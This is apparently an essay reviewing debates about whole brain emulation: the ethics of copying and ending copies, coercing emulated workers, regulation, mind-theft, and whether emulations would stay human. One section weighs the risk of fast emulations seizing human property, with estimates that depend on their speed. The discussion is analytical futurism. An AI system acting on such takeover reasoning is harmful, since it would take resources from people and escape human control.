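Hanson thinks an emulation would regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of itself that it chose not to remember. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* suggests that ending copies this way could cause serious conflict, since each copy is a complete person. It adds that copies with only enough computing time for their task would have little chance to plan a revolt.

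Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. The survey didn't ask about a copy that ends while another copy continues. Employers wouldn't need most people to agree to being copied and ended, because one willing person could supply a million workers. But a copy of that person might no longer agree when it was about to be ended.

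Retirement at very low speed would be kinder, and Hanson expects it to be very cheap. It wouldn't be with current designs, because an emulation needs most of its chips just to hold its synapses in memory, however slowly it runs. To make retirement that cheap, engineers would have to move retired minds to slower, cheaper storage.

Caplan asks why owners wouldn't force emulations to work by threatening them with pain. Hanson answers that threats help mainly with routine physical labour, and that pain is not what motivates the world's most productive people (quoted in Caplan's 2016 rejoinder on Econlib). *The Age of Em* adds that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. Caplan responds that studies of motivation cover workers who can quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death.

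The Soviet example shows that people can do difficult work under terror, though not that terror works better than pay. Hanson's point about profit is also weaker than it seems. If a free emulation costs little more than her hardware, an owner gains little by not paying her, but he could still gain by denying her leisure or making her work when she would rather stop. Emulations would therefore need legal protection even in a competitive market.

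### Whether law would allow it

Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could prevent his scenario, but thinks such regulation would require intrusive surveillance. Shulman adds that a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them. If the permissive country's economy doubled every few weeks, other countries would have almost no time to respond.

Slower growth would weaken that pressure considerably. A country that grew a few percentage points faster than its neighbours would take decades to dominate them, and those neighbours could change their laws in the meantime. Laws would also be easier to enforce while each emulation filled a data centre. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) thought the most likely outcome was that people would develop emulation and use it for "moderately cooperative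 ends".

Governments might also intervene long before emulations entered the labour market. The first emulations would probably have impaired minds, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compares creating software that can suffer to engineering disabled infants for research.

### The position of ordinary humans

As in Hanson's 1994 essay, ordinary people lose their wages and have to live on what they own. Their share of the world's wealth falls while the total amount they own rises quickly. Caplan thinks Hanson makes this sound worse than it is. He compares these people to a car company's shareholders, whom nobody pities for leaving the assembly work to others.

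This comfortable retirement depends on explosive growth. If investments doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, and almost anyone with savings could live on them. At a 10% annual return, $1,000 would earn only $100 in a year. If emulations took most jobs without causing such rapid growth, people with no property would need public support.

Humans would also have to keep their property. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that emulations could find a way to take everybody's income. Hanson hopes emulations would respect human property because they would rely on the same courts and banks. Caplan replies that fast emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year.

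That calculation requires about a hundred generations a year, so with generations of 25 years, emulations would have to run 2,500 times faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, the same assumption gives a risk of 2% a year, and at five times, 0.1%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but Caplan's argument shows how much of the danger comes from speed. Hanson answered that he was offering "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

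### Karnofsky's digital people

The writer Holden Karnofsky reaches a similarly dramatic conclusion without most of Hanson's detail, which he finds "overly specific". In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he treats immortality as a minor effect and expects larger effects from productivity, better social science, control over people's surroundings, settlement of space, and societies that can stop themselves from changing.

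His most original argument is about social science. People who meditate differ from people who don't in many other ways, so it is hard to tell what meditation does. A digital person could make two copies, have one meditate for several years, and compare them. Because the copies would start out identical, a few of them could show how meditation affects that person without a large trial. Learning what works for people in general would still require copying many different people.

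Such experiments could happen well before mass copying. At $200 an hour, running one copy continuously for three years of its own time would cost about $5 million. That is expensive for advice about meditation but reasonable for a trial of an addiction treatment, provided the emulation reproduced the relevant chemistry.

Karnofsky's darker prediction is that societies could stop changing. Whoever controls a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever someone threatened the ruler. He notes that the same method could protect human rights permanently. Outsiders could still switch off or alter the computer, so he imagines the strongest version of this stability in distant space, after a long period of growth. A dictator on Earth could rule an emulated population this way much sooner, but only while he controlled the building that housed the computer.

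### Theft, conflict and the order of discoveries

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This fits the case where hardware is the last requirement met and there is no hardware surplus. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the world would then start with more emulations.

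They think the safety of emulation depends largely on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but emulations are more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. Publishing the research openly would make emulation safer if processing time is secure, but might make it more dangerous if it isn't.

Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, because a thief who stole a copy could torture it for secrets or make it work without pay. Early thefts would be difficult because sending a two-petabyte mind over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 18 days, and the thief would then need a data centre to run it. Governments and large companies could manage that, but ordinary criminals probably couldn't until hardware became much cheaper.

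Some opponents of emulation research worry that researchers would learn how parts of the brain work long before they could emulate a whole person, and that AI developers could use those discoveries at once. If powerful AI is dangerous, a project that stopped halfway would have increased the danger without producing any trustworthy emulated humans. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain model would increase the danger further, because it is easier to train software to be capable than to make it think as a person does.

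*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

That reply is convincing for brain mapping. It is less reassuring about research into the rules by which brains learn, which emulation requires and where one discovery could matter far more than an average grant. And since AI is likely to come first anyway, Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to hurry is now much less persuasive.

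### How long they would stay human

All the predictions that rely on human psychology assume that emulations keep it. One of the least certain assumptions in Hanson's book, according to Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), is that human-level intelligence will remain hard to understand. A commenter on Caplan's first post asked why owners with an endless supply of minds to experiment on wouldn't just remove self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part that engineers could remove while leaving the rest working. He expects smaller changes, such as less interest in art, sex or parenting.

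Shulman agrees that most experiments would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but thinks competition could force owners to adopt profitable changes, even ones that risked causing insanity. Over time, the population might lose everything that earlier humans and emulations valued.

Hanson's timetable makes his assumption harder to believe. He expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of ordinary time, but emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years. Researchers with so much time and so many willing subjects would probably learn to do more than tweak emulated minds. At five times human speed, emulations would experience the era as ten years at most, and might well stay recognisably human throughout.

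### What copying changes without cheap hardware

*The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) reports that its author first thought backups and faster thinking wouldn't change much by themselves. The predicted changes differ greatly in how many emulations they require and how cheap the emulations must be.

| Predicted change | What it needs besides a working emulation |
|---|---|
| An accident no longer has to mean death | Storage for a backup |
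| A rare skill outlives its owner and exists in several places | One data centre for each running copy |
| Experiments on identical copies of a person | A few data centres |
| Inspectors with tested, unchanging loyalties | A few data centres |
| Professional fees close to the cost of hardware | Hardware cheaper than a professional, and competing originals |
| Most people unable to earn a living | Hardware cheaper than an ordinary worker, and good robots |
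| A loyal official watching every resident | Billions of cheap emulations |
| Crowded cities and an era that lasts a year or two | Cheap hardware and speeds near 1,000 times human |

The first four changes follow from copying alone, even at today's hardware prices. The drives needed to store a mind would cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of running it.

Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train an emulation to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. Copying would end the shortage of good lawyers but create a shortage of computers to run them on. If running a copy cost $40,000 an hour, copies would compete only with people who earned more than $80 million for a 2,000-hour year. At $200 an hour, they would compete with anyone earning more than $400,000.
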